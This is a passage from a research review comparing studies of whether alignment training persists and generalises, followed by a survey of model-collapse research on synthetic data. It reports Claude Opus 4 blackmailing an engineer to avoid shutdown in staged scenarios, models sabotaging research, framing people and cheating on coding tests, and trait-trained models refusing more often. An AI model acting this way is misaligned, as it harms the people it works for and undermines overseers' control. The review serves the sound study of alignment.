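The document model's advantage had disappeared by 5,000 examples of later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh nevertheless conclude that documents are more robust to later training than question-and-answer data. This is true of the scores at 2,500 examples, where the document model was still ahead, but not of how much each model lost. The document model had lost 29 points by then, and the question-and-answer model had lost none. Both scores later rose, probably because the models got better at answering questions. Ordinary instruction training also raised the score of a base model that had seen no animal data, from about 10% to between 17% and 20%.

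Their documents were less varied than the question-and-answer data. They covered 40 subject areas but deliberately repeated phrases about welfare, and the average similarity between documents was 0.48, compared with 0.21 between question-and-answer pairs. The paper suggests that this concentration might make the lesson more durable under later training. The large fall in the table suggests the reverse, but the comparison is inconclusive because the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens and training on them produced a much higher starting score.

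The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. With the same instructions, documents from one version of Google's Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, while those from Grok and Claude models led to 37.3% and 38.4%. Each score comes from a single training run, but a gap this large would make it hard to separate the effect of source diversity from that of source quality.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and they suggest this is why their effect faded while that of Tice and colleagues lasted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which began with a base model, though RL for general helpfulness did not. The amount of training on documents seems a more likely reason. The compassion model was trained on about 5 million tokens of documents,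 using small added matrices, whereas all the weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter model were trained on 5.5 billion tokens.

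## Studies of frontier models by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested alignment training on models close to the ones they sell, using a broad range of training situations. However, the quality of the responses in the alignment data had the largest effect in Anthropic's study, and the kind of behaviour that was rewarded had the largest effect in OpenAI's. Both companies found that alignment persisted through further training, but neither tested whether more varied alignment data made it persist longer.

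### The failure that Anthropic set out to fix

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs of a staged scenario. They considered whether part of its training had encouraged such behaviour, or whether its alignment training had not covered the situation.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the misbehavior was mostly due to a gap in what the alignment training covered. The vast majority of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenario the model acts on its own and uses tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model seems to have learned aligned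 behavior partly as a trait of a character called Claude rather than of AIs in general.

If a gap in coverage caused the failure, more varied alignment data is an obvious remedy. But most of Anthropic's experiments changed what the data taught without changing how varied it was.

### Similar scenarios and unlike advice

The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took a misaligned action, averaged over scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

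| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of good decisions, in scenarios much like the test, had little effect by itself. To get better responses, the team added an instruction to Claude's system prompt during data generation, for instance to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses reasoned about the ethics of the choice, while the old ones had often simply not taken the opportunity to misbehave. The team repeated some of the comparisons with each dataset cut to 8,000 conversations and got similar results, so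 dataset size does not explain why the new responses worked better.

In one of the advice conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The advice data matched the larger set of similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

The advice data was unlike the test, but that does not make it varied. Its responses also differed in quality because Claude had rewritten them.

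Two steps in producing the advice data allow a rough comparison of prompt variety with response quality. In one, Claude revised the prompts to make them more realistic and avoid recurring patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the other step, which rewrote the responses, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The comparison may understate the effect of variety, because the unrevised prompts already covered many principles and types of situation.

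An independent experiment shows that a stated reason can extend a behaviour far beyond the subject of the training data, without making that data more varied. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box. On questions outside mathematics, the model boxed its answers 10.3% of the time. The rate was 94.5% when every training response began with the same sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer.

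However, the content of the reason cannot be the whole explanation, because a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy do not know why. They found a similar benefit from fuller reasoning when they trained models to show concern for animals, but the comparison data in that experiment also contained reasons, though more ordinary ones.

Anthropic's released models offer weaker evidence on whether alignment training carries over to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have achieved perfect scores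 on the old scenarios, but this does not rule out failures in other situations. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on deliberately varied documents before SFT. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. Some criticized the constitution or were only loosely related to it. With a large set of these documents and many stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

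The most effective documents resembled ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. The team believes the range of formats helped. But these documents also explored the constitution more fully than the alternatives, some of which only stated that Claude follows it. A set of blog posts alone, of the same size and quality, would have been a better comparison.

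Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories showed AI characters setting boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. They made the training data more varied but also larger. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

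### Unused tools and varied system prompts

The experiment that most deliberately changed the variety of training data added unused tools and more varied system prompts to Anthropic's plain-chat RL tasks. Some of the new prompts described a situation in which helping with the user's harmful request would supposedly be acceptable.

Mixing the altered tasks with the plain ones made the model improve faster on the staged scenarios. In their detailed account of the results, Kutasov and colleagues describe the gain as small but significant, although their introduction says that these tasks "substantially reduced" misalignment.

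It is unclear how much of even this gain came from variety. The staged scenarios used as the test have tools and detailed system prompts, so adding these to the training tasks made them more like the test as well as more varied. It probably also made them harder, since a system prompt that excuses a harmful request makes that request less straightforward to refuse. Giving every task the same tools and long system prompt could separate these effects. If the model improved just as fast, the variety of the additions would not have mattered.

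Kutasov and colleagues also see support for diversity in the results of combining their methods. The documents, advice conversations and RL tasks differ greatly, and their benefits add up. But each also adds more alignment data, and the team did not compare the combination with an equal amount of the best single kind. None of these comparisons included later training, so all of this evidence concerns carry-over rather than durability.

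### Persistence through reinforcement learning

The four versions of a smaller Claude model that the team put through RL differed in their earlier training.

| Version | Constitution documents | SFT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General tasks, mostly unrelated to safety |
| Documents | Yes | The same general tasks |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality responses focused on harmlessness |
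| Documents and values | Yes | Answers about the model's values and beliefs |

The better-aligned versions kept their lead on the staged scenarios, the questions about the constitution and the broader audit. They continued to show more admirable behaviour and less misbehaviour.

Because the RL tasks targeted harmlessness, they were a good test of whether RL alone would let the baseline catch up, but not of whether alignment survives neutral or opposing training. The experiment also provides little evidence about variety, because the four versions differed in the content and amount of their alignment data.

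OpenAI has run a more neutral test with a different set of documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved AIs. The model then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. It still did better on questions close to the documents than a model that was not trained on them. On realistic agent tasks, the two models were indistinguishable on average, even though the documents came in several formats.

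De la Fuente and Conmy measured erosion under neutral training more directly. They took two Qwen3 32B models that Li and colleagues had released after their work on model spec midtraining, one with the midtraining and one with only the alignment SFT. They trained both on general instructions, using answers the student model had written itself. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on the staged scenarios, and the model with midtraining had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. It seems documents can slow erosion, but a model can still lose a large part of its alignment when the later training does not reward it.

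### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, built their data around 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one domain, along with criteria for grading the response. In one conversation, a user wants to update the firmware of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a VIP tour. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or limits it to a few robots on their chargers and prepares a way to reverse it.

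These conversations made up 5% of the trait model's RL data, and the rest was ordinary. A comparison model started from the same point and had the same amount of RL, all on ordinary data. The trait model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not used in training, and the average gain was 9.1 points. When the team corrected for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant. Sixteen of the evaluations used real user traffic. The trait model did better on 14 of those, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

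Some of the trait model's improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate on the alignment evaluations was 23.9% for the trait model and 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chats the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore rescored 20 evaluations using only the questions that neither model refused. The trait model still did better on 19 of them, with an average gain of 11 points.

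That average overstates the improvement beyond the trained traits, because seven of the 20 evaluations measured those traits and account for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points. The gain was less than 2 points on scheming, compliance with OpenAI's model spec, and two of the three deception tests. However, refusing may have been the right response to many of the excluded questions, so the rescoring could understate the improvement.

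### Training on health conversations alone

If these gains came from the breadth of the data, restricting it to one domain should have reduced them. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with health conversations as the special 5%, again rewarding beneficial behaviour. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were statistically significant.

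The largest gain the team highlights was on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The health-only model scored 0.400 for not cheating, and the comparison model scored 0.136. The model trained on all 12 domains scored 0.364 on the tasks that neither it nor the comparison model refused, which was nearly all of them. On this test, training on 12 domains was no better than training on one. However, in a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour, the 12-domain model cheated on impossible coding tasks about as often as the comparison model.

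Training also carried over in the other direction. A model whose special data excluded health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all domains.

The health-only result is the reverse of emergent misalignment. OpenAI had earlier found that training a model to give incorrect answers in any one of many narrow domains made it broadly misaligned. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good and bad behaviour depend on a few shared tendencies, which training in any domain can strengthen. To look for such tendencies, they compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The scores were only weakly correlated (0.107 on average), but one common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is modest support for the idea, and it comes from a small group of related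 models.

The training data in the health-only experiment was also fairly varied. Health conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was the same ordinary mixture that the comparison model received, so the model still practised many other tasks. The health conversations themselves probably tested several traits, from honesty about evidence to caution about risk. The experiment shows that good conduct learned in one domain can carry over to others, but not that a model trained only on health conversations would do as well.

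### The same conversations with a different reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations, spanning all the traits and domains, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead. This model did not improve significantly over the comparison model on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven.

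Varied prompts were therefore not enough, because the reward determines which responses become more likely in the situations those prompts present. A model rewarded for pleasing the user with the 620 robots may learn to push the update through to all of them.

The trait and helpfulness rewards may have differed in precision as well as content. Each conversation in the trait data came with its own grading criteria, while a general standard of helpfulness could be less precise. Rewarding helpfulness with equally detailed criteria would show whether precision mattered.

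The trait model scored 7.1 points higher than the comparison model on a software engineering test, a surprisingly large benefit from changing 5% of the data. An unusually poor comparison run could explain this and would also inflate the alignment gains. But the model with the helpfulness reward did no better than the comparison model on the alignment and health evaluations, so a poor comparison run seems unlikely to account for the alignment gains.

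### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI tested persistence by changing the prompt and then by changing the weights. In the prompt test, the team told both models to act as bad medical advisers. Averaged over five health and mental-health evaluations, the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait model still responded to instructions. Both models had received the same amount of RL, so the difference in their training data is a plausible cause of the trait model's smaller drop. But the prompt test did not change the weights, so it does not measure durability.

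For the second test, the team fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell. Higher scores are better on every test, including the one named "misalignment".

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
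| Compliance with the model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, at least by the HealthBench score, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This is the most direct evidence in either company's study that alignment training can slow the loss of alignment under harmful later training.

The cause is uncertain because the two models differed in more than the trait data. The model in the first column had no RL training, as Jagadeesh and colleagues state, while the trait model had a full RL run in which 95% of the data was unrelated to the traits. Long RL of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change. The comparison model from the earlier experiments, which had the same amount of RL on ordinary data, would have been a much better baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their result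 does not separate the effect of the trait data from that of RL in general, and they call the evidence preliminary.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment tends to appear late in training, so a small difference in learning speed could also have had a large effect. If the trait model learned the bad advice slightly more slowly, the fine-tuning may have ended before the misalignment spread. Scores at several points during the fine-tuning would show whether the misalignment spread less in the trait model or only later.

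The test also doesn't show whether variety contributed to the resistance. Jagadeesh and colleagues had already trained one model on health conversations alone and another on the varied conversations using a helpfulness reward. Giving both the same harmful fine-tuning would have shown whether training on 12 domains protects a model better than training on one, and whether the protection depends on the reward.

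### Variety, quality and reward compared

In the most informative comparisons at the two companies, Anthropic kept the process for producing advice prompts and improved the responses, while OpenAI kept the conversations and changed the reward. In both cases, most of the gain depended on that change. Responses in SFT, like the reward in RL, determine what the model learns to do with a prompt. A broad set of prompts cannot make up for training the model to respond to them badly. The harm that BeaverTails did in *GR-SAP*, despite its broad coverage, also suggests this.

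Anthropic and OpenAI varied different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Anthropic gained something by varying the settings of its RL tasks. Those tasks already covered many topics but lacked tools, so the additions filled a specific gap. OpenAI limited the subject matter of a small part of a large mixture to a single domain and still got broad improvement. Variety in subject matter may matter least for conduct, since being honest about a medical study has a lot in common with being honest about a failed software test.

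The number of traits may also be a poor measure of variety. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time and measured how well the models then followed other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would improve the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted this better (0.45). OpenAI's 15 traits could therefore overlap much more, or much less, than one would guess from their names.

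Liu and colleagues also report that models resisted adversarial pressure better when the values they were trained on were more similar by this internal measure. If such models also resist later training better, a developer who wants alignment to last might do better to train on traits that reinforce one another than on a more varied set.

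## Model collapse: how training on model output reduces variety

When models train on text or images that earlier models produced, they can lose quality, variety or both, which researchers call model collapse. This matters for durability because models now write much of the data used in alignment training, and the alignment dynamics theory predicts that narrower responses erode faster. But studies of collapse measure how well models predict text or generate images, and how varied their output is. None of the experiments below tests alignment, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly.

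Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define it as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

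### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error that build up over generations. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because each model learns from a finite number of examples. The second is the model's limited capacity to fit the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two equal peaks will peak between them, however much data there is. The third is imperfect training, which misses the best fit the model could reach.

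Sampling error alone can remove rare cases. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to harmful requests are of an unusual type, such as refusals that also suggest where to get help. A sample of 200 answers will contain two of these on average, but there is a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) that it will contain none. A new model that fits such a sample exactly will never produce that type of answer, and neither will any model trained on its output.

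A type that remains after the first generation can still disappear in a later one. If sampling is the only source of error, each type's expected share stays constant, but the process settles only when one type remains. The probability that a given type is the one that remains equals its original share, so the unusual refusal has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

The same process increases narrowness as the alignment dynamics theory measures it, by the sum of squared probabilities. If each generation copies the proportions in M samples from the last, one step gives

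$$1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \hat p_i^{\,2}\Big]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the old share of type i and $\hat p_i$ the new one. Ten equally common refusals have a sum of squares of 0.1. After 100 generations with 100 samples each, the expected value is 0.67, which is about what one and a half equally common refusals would give.

### The Gaussian case

A similar calculation applies to continuous data. Take a Gaussian distribution, draw n samples, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After t generations,

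$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. About 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues use this unbiased estimate in their theorem and prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variances offset the shrinkage in almost all the others. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. Under maximum likelihood, which divides by n, a typical run retains about 13%, compared with an average of 37%.

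Larger samples slow the loss of variety. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by only about 1% over 100 generations. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for simple models, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or older data stays in the training set.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same point about sample size to argue that total collapse is no practical threat to pretraining. When each generation copies the proportions in a sample of the last, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect. However, individual rare cases can disappear much sooner, and alignment datasets are much smaller than the web. A type of answer that occurs once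 in 10,000 examples would be missing from 44% of random sets of 8,192, the number Huang and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, and used the continuations to train the next generation. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, although those models made ten passes through the data rather than five.

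The later models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also some that was extremely unlikely. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth model after the original wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising such repetition during generation doubled the perplexity, so forcing a model to vary its words evidently does not restore the variety of the original data.

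Generating the text with beam search probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation and removes unlikely text by design, so the output would have been narrow even without sampling error. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability instead.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In both the Gaussian case and the harsher language-model experiment, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

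They proved their main result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from d input features. Each generation adds T examples, whose y-values come from the latest fitted model plus random noise with variance σ². The expected test errors of the nth model are

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}.$$

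When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the full amount of new noise to the existing errors. When data accumulates, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much. Test error depends on the square of that shift, so the batch's contribution scales with 1/i². The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, even though the original data's share of the training set falls towards zero.

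Accumulation also increases the amount of training data, so the team considered a third arrangement where each model trains on a fresh synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The table shows approximate errors relative to the first model.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with larger datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
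| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Larger datasets help a great deal, but only keeping the old data stops the error from growing indefinitely.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Test error rose with each generation under replacement, and stayed level or fell under accumulation. It rose faster when the models generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helped even though it was model output.

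Accumulating data did not fully preserve variety. In an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still generated both men and women but stopped generating details such as glasses. Their test error also rose slowly. A bound on average error therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep generating rare features.

### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached the much more pessimistic conclusion, also for linear regression, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

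They consider a single round of training on n examples, of which a share $p_2$ is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far that rule is from the true one. In the simplest case, with many more examples than features, the test error is approximately

$$E\approx \sigma^2\frac dn+p_2^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The developer can remove the second term only by reducing the share of synthetic data towards zero or improving its quality.

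The size of this floor depends heavily on the share of synthetic data. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor with 10% synthetic data is 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 100 examples per feature. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, which the ordinary error doesn't reach until there are 10,000 examples per feature. A 1% share can therefore cause strong collapse in the paper's sense but make no practical difference until the dataset is very large.

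The team also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and model-written stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. The team expects improvement to plateau eventually, but the synthetic stories were good and the models had not yet plateaued. In a test with only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

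In this theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because the best weight for them approaches zero as the amount of real data grows. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) also describes collapse as a change in how much a model gains from more data, and connects this change to the loss of rare cases.

### Why the two results disagree

The two regression results are compatible because they answer different questions and make different assumptions about synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model trained on a mixture keeps improving as it gets more data, as it would with real data alone. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original value does not grow without limit, but it could still count as collapse by a stricter standard.

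In the accumulation theorem, synthetic examples are wrong only because earlier models learned from noisy samples. Larger batches would make those models and their output more accurate. The strong collapse theorem assumes a fixed level of error in the synthetic data, and adding more data does not reduce it. A developer who keeps generating examples with one flawed model is closer to the second case.

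Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They applied all eight to the regression experiment with accumulation and replacement.

| Definition of collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| Error rises at all | Yes | Yes |
| Error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| The benefit of more data changes | Yes | Yes |
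| Variance shrinks to zero | No | No |
| Common types disappear or merge | No | No |
| Rare cases disappear | No | No |
| Invented cases appear | No | No |

Neither arrangement collapses by the definitions that concern variety. The regression model adds fresh noise of the same size in every generation, so its output stays varied even as its predictions get worse. The mathematical dispute over accumulation is therefore about accuracy, and it gives little evidence on whether synthetic data would make a model's refusals narrower.

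The Gaussian theorem also combines two separate effects. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the fitted mean drifts, not because rare cases are lost. They also note that perplexity in the OPT experiment rose at first, then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which would not count as collapse under several of the definitions.

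Schaeffer and colleagues predict that developers who keep their real data will avoid catastrophic or unlimited increases in error, but that their models will lose some rare cases. They could not say how many or how fast, because researchers had not connected variety-based definitions of model collapse to realistic assumptions about how data accumulates.

### From generating new images to copying old ones

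In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for signs of collapse that appear before the variance falls much. They trained image generators on between 1,024 and 32,768 photographs from a standard collection, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. They scored each model by the average distance from each of its images to the nearest image in its training set. A low score suggests that the model is copying.

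With the largest starting set, the first models produced new images and the later ones reproduced their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, and faster with smaller starting sets. With 1,024 photographs, even the first model mostly copied its training images.

The number of training images never changed, so the team looked for a change in the images themselves. They estimated the entropy of each training set from the distances between neighbouring images, and found that it fell with every generation. Across all the runs, entropy correlated with the logarithm of the copying score at 0.91, while variance correlated with it much more weakly. The images had gathered into many tight clusters that together still covered about the same range. A developer who checked only the overall spread of a dataset would miss this narrowing.

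The correlation is probably weaker evidence that low entropy causes copying than it seems, because both measures depend on distances to the nearest image. When training images are close together, a generated image in the same region will be close to one of them even if the model has copied nothing. The side-by-side pictures are better evidence because they show later models reproducing particular training images.

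As a remedy, Shi and colleagues picked high-entropy subsets from a pool of real and generated images. They report that this slowed the shift to copying and improved image quality. Their method selects varied examples from those available, whereas the repetition penalty in the OPT experiment forced the model to generate unlikely ones.

### When several models learn from one another

Models trained on web text learn from other models' output as well as their own. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models would resist collapse better than a single one. They divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it, and divided it equally among them for the next round.

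The single model was best at first, since it trained on all the data, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 small models started badly but improved over the ten rounds. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity for both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger, 350-million-parameter OPT model, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

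Part of the advantage comes from training each model on less data. In a group of 16, each model trains on a sixteenth of the text, so it trains less on poor data in each round. Hodel and West accept this, but suggest that the models also benefit from text that differs from their own output. Their follow-up tests indicate that the amount of data cannot explain the whole difference. Hodel and West measured only how well the models predicted real text, so it is unclear whether the text the groups generated was more varied.

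They also tried to make the text more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Unlike differences between models, this added randomness did not help, and at the highest setting it made the larger groups much worse.

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) found that adding models can worsen collapse. They studied one model that writes captions for images and another that draws images from captions, starting from 1,000 captioned photographs. When both models kept training on the synthetic data, collapse was more severe than when each trained alone. Collapse was less severe when the added model was frozen (its weights no longer changed) and had been trained on human-made data.

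Hu and colleagues also found that collapse can increase variety. The images became less varied over ten generations, but the captions became more varied and used a larger vocabulary while their grammar and fluency got worse. Judged only by the number of distinct words, the captions would have seemed to improve.

Some changes in the images had a consistent direction. Colours became more saturated in each generation, and the model drew more women when asked for people in various occupations, even in occupations where it already drew mostly women. When the team reduced the saturation after each generation, the gender shift became smaller. Sampling error has no preferred direction, so it cannot explain this drift, and a larger sample would not prevent it.

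Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, offer a theory that may reconcile the experiments with several models. They represent each model as a point, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. Real data and frozen models are stable sources because they do not change during training. For regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from any model that has no path of arrows leading to it from a stable source.

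In one of their examples, model A learns only from itself. Model B learns from A and also from a stable source. Both collapse, because A's growing errors keep reaching B. Giving B real data is therefore not enough if one of its other sources is unstable. But if A also received stable data, the errors of both models would stay bounded, however many rounds they trained for.

This fits the benefit of a frozen captioning or drawing model, which acts as a stable source. It also suggests that dividing text among 16 models would only delay collapse in the runs without real text, because those runs have no stable source. The theory assumes that all the models are meant to learn the same distribution, so it does not apply when developers deliberately train their models to behave differently.

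### Filtering and weighting synthetic data

Developers can also control which synthetic examples enter the training set. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe proposals to watermark generated content so that developers can find and remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies how to weight real and synthetic examples, partly because a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained on real data alone. Hu and colleagues made synthetic datasets more durable by using more computation to generate each example, although standard quality measures barely changed.

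Verification brings in information that the generating model may lack. For example, if a program must pass a set of tests before it enters the training data, the tests keep out some of the model's mistakes. Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that rigorous studies of filtering were still lacking.

A filter can protect quality while reducing variety. Suppose a judge model accepts unusual refusals half as often as ordinary ones. An unusual type of refusal that starts at 1% of responses falls to 0.5% after one round of generation and filtering, and to about 0.03% after five. Generating more samples would not help, because the type disappears mainly through the judge's preference, not through chance. A developer could instead set a quota for each type of response or apply the filter within each type.

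### How laboratories use synthetic data

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, realistic pretraining uses growing datasets, improving filters, and synthetic text that accumulates alongside real text while the share of real text falls. Developers do not normally delete their real data and train a hundred successive models on each other's output. Schaeffer and colleagues also know of no frontier model that starts from its predecessor's weights. The experiments that train new models from scratch on accumulated data come closest to these conditions, though their models are far smaller.

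Alignment data usually passes through fewer generations but depends more heavily on model output. Huang and colleagues had one model write all their safe answers, and Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write and revise advice for training other versions of Claude. This is closer to the single-round mixture in the strong collapse theorem than to a long chain of Gaussians, so the main risk is a consistent flaw or narrow style in the generator. If each new model writes data for its successor, the small losses from sampling and filtering can add up, unless something stable, such as a fixed set of human-written examples, stays in the mixture.

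The comparison with alignment has a further limit. Collapse researchers treat any departure from the original distribution as an error, but alignment training is supposed to change the distribution. If 1% of a model's answers contained instructions for making a bomb, a developer would want those answers to disappear. Losing an unusual but safe kind of refusal, however, would reduce variety among the aligned responses. Both losses reduce the overall variety of the model's output, so a test of whether collapse matters for durability would have to measure variety among the aligned responses alone.

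## Whether training on synthetic or self-generated data weakens alignment

Training on model output can severely weaken alignment, even when every training example is safe. In the most extreme case so far, a mechanism other than model collapse seems more likely to be responsible. Model collapse also results from training on model output, but it is a loss of variety, and safety and variety do not reliably decline together.

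### Answers from people, one model or four

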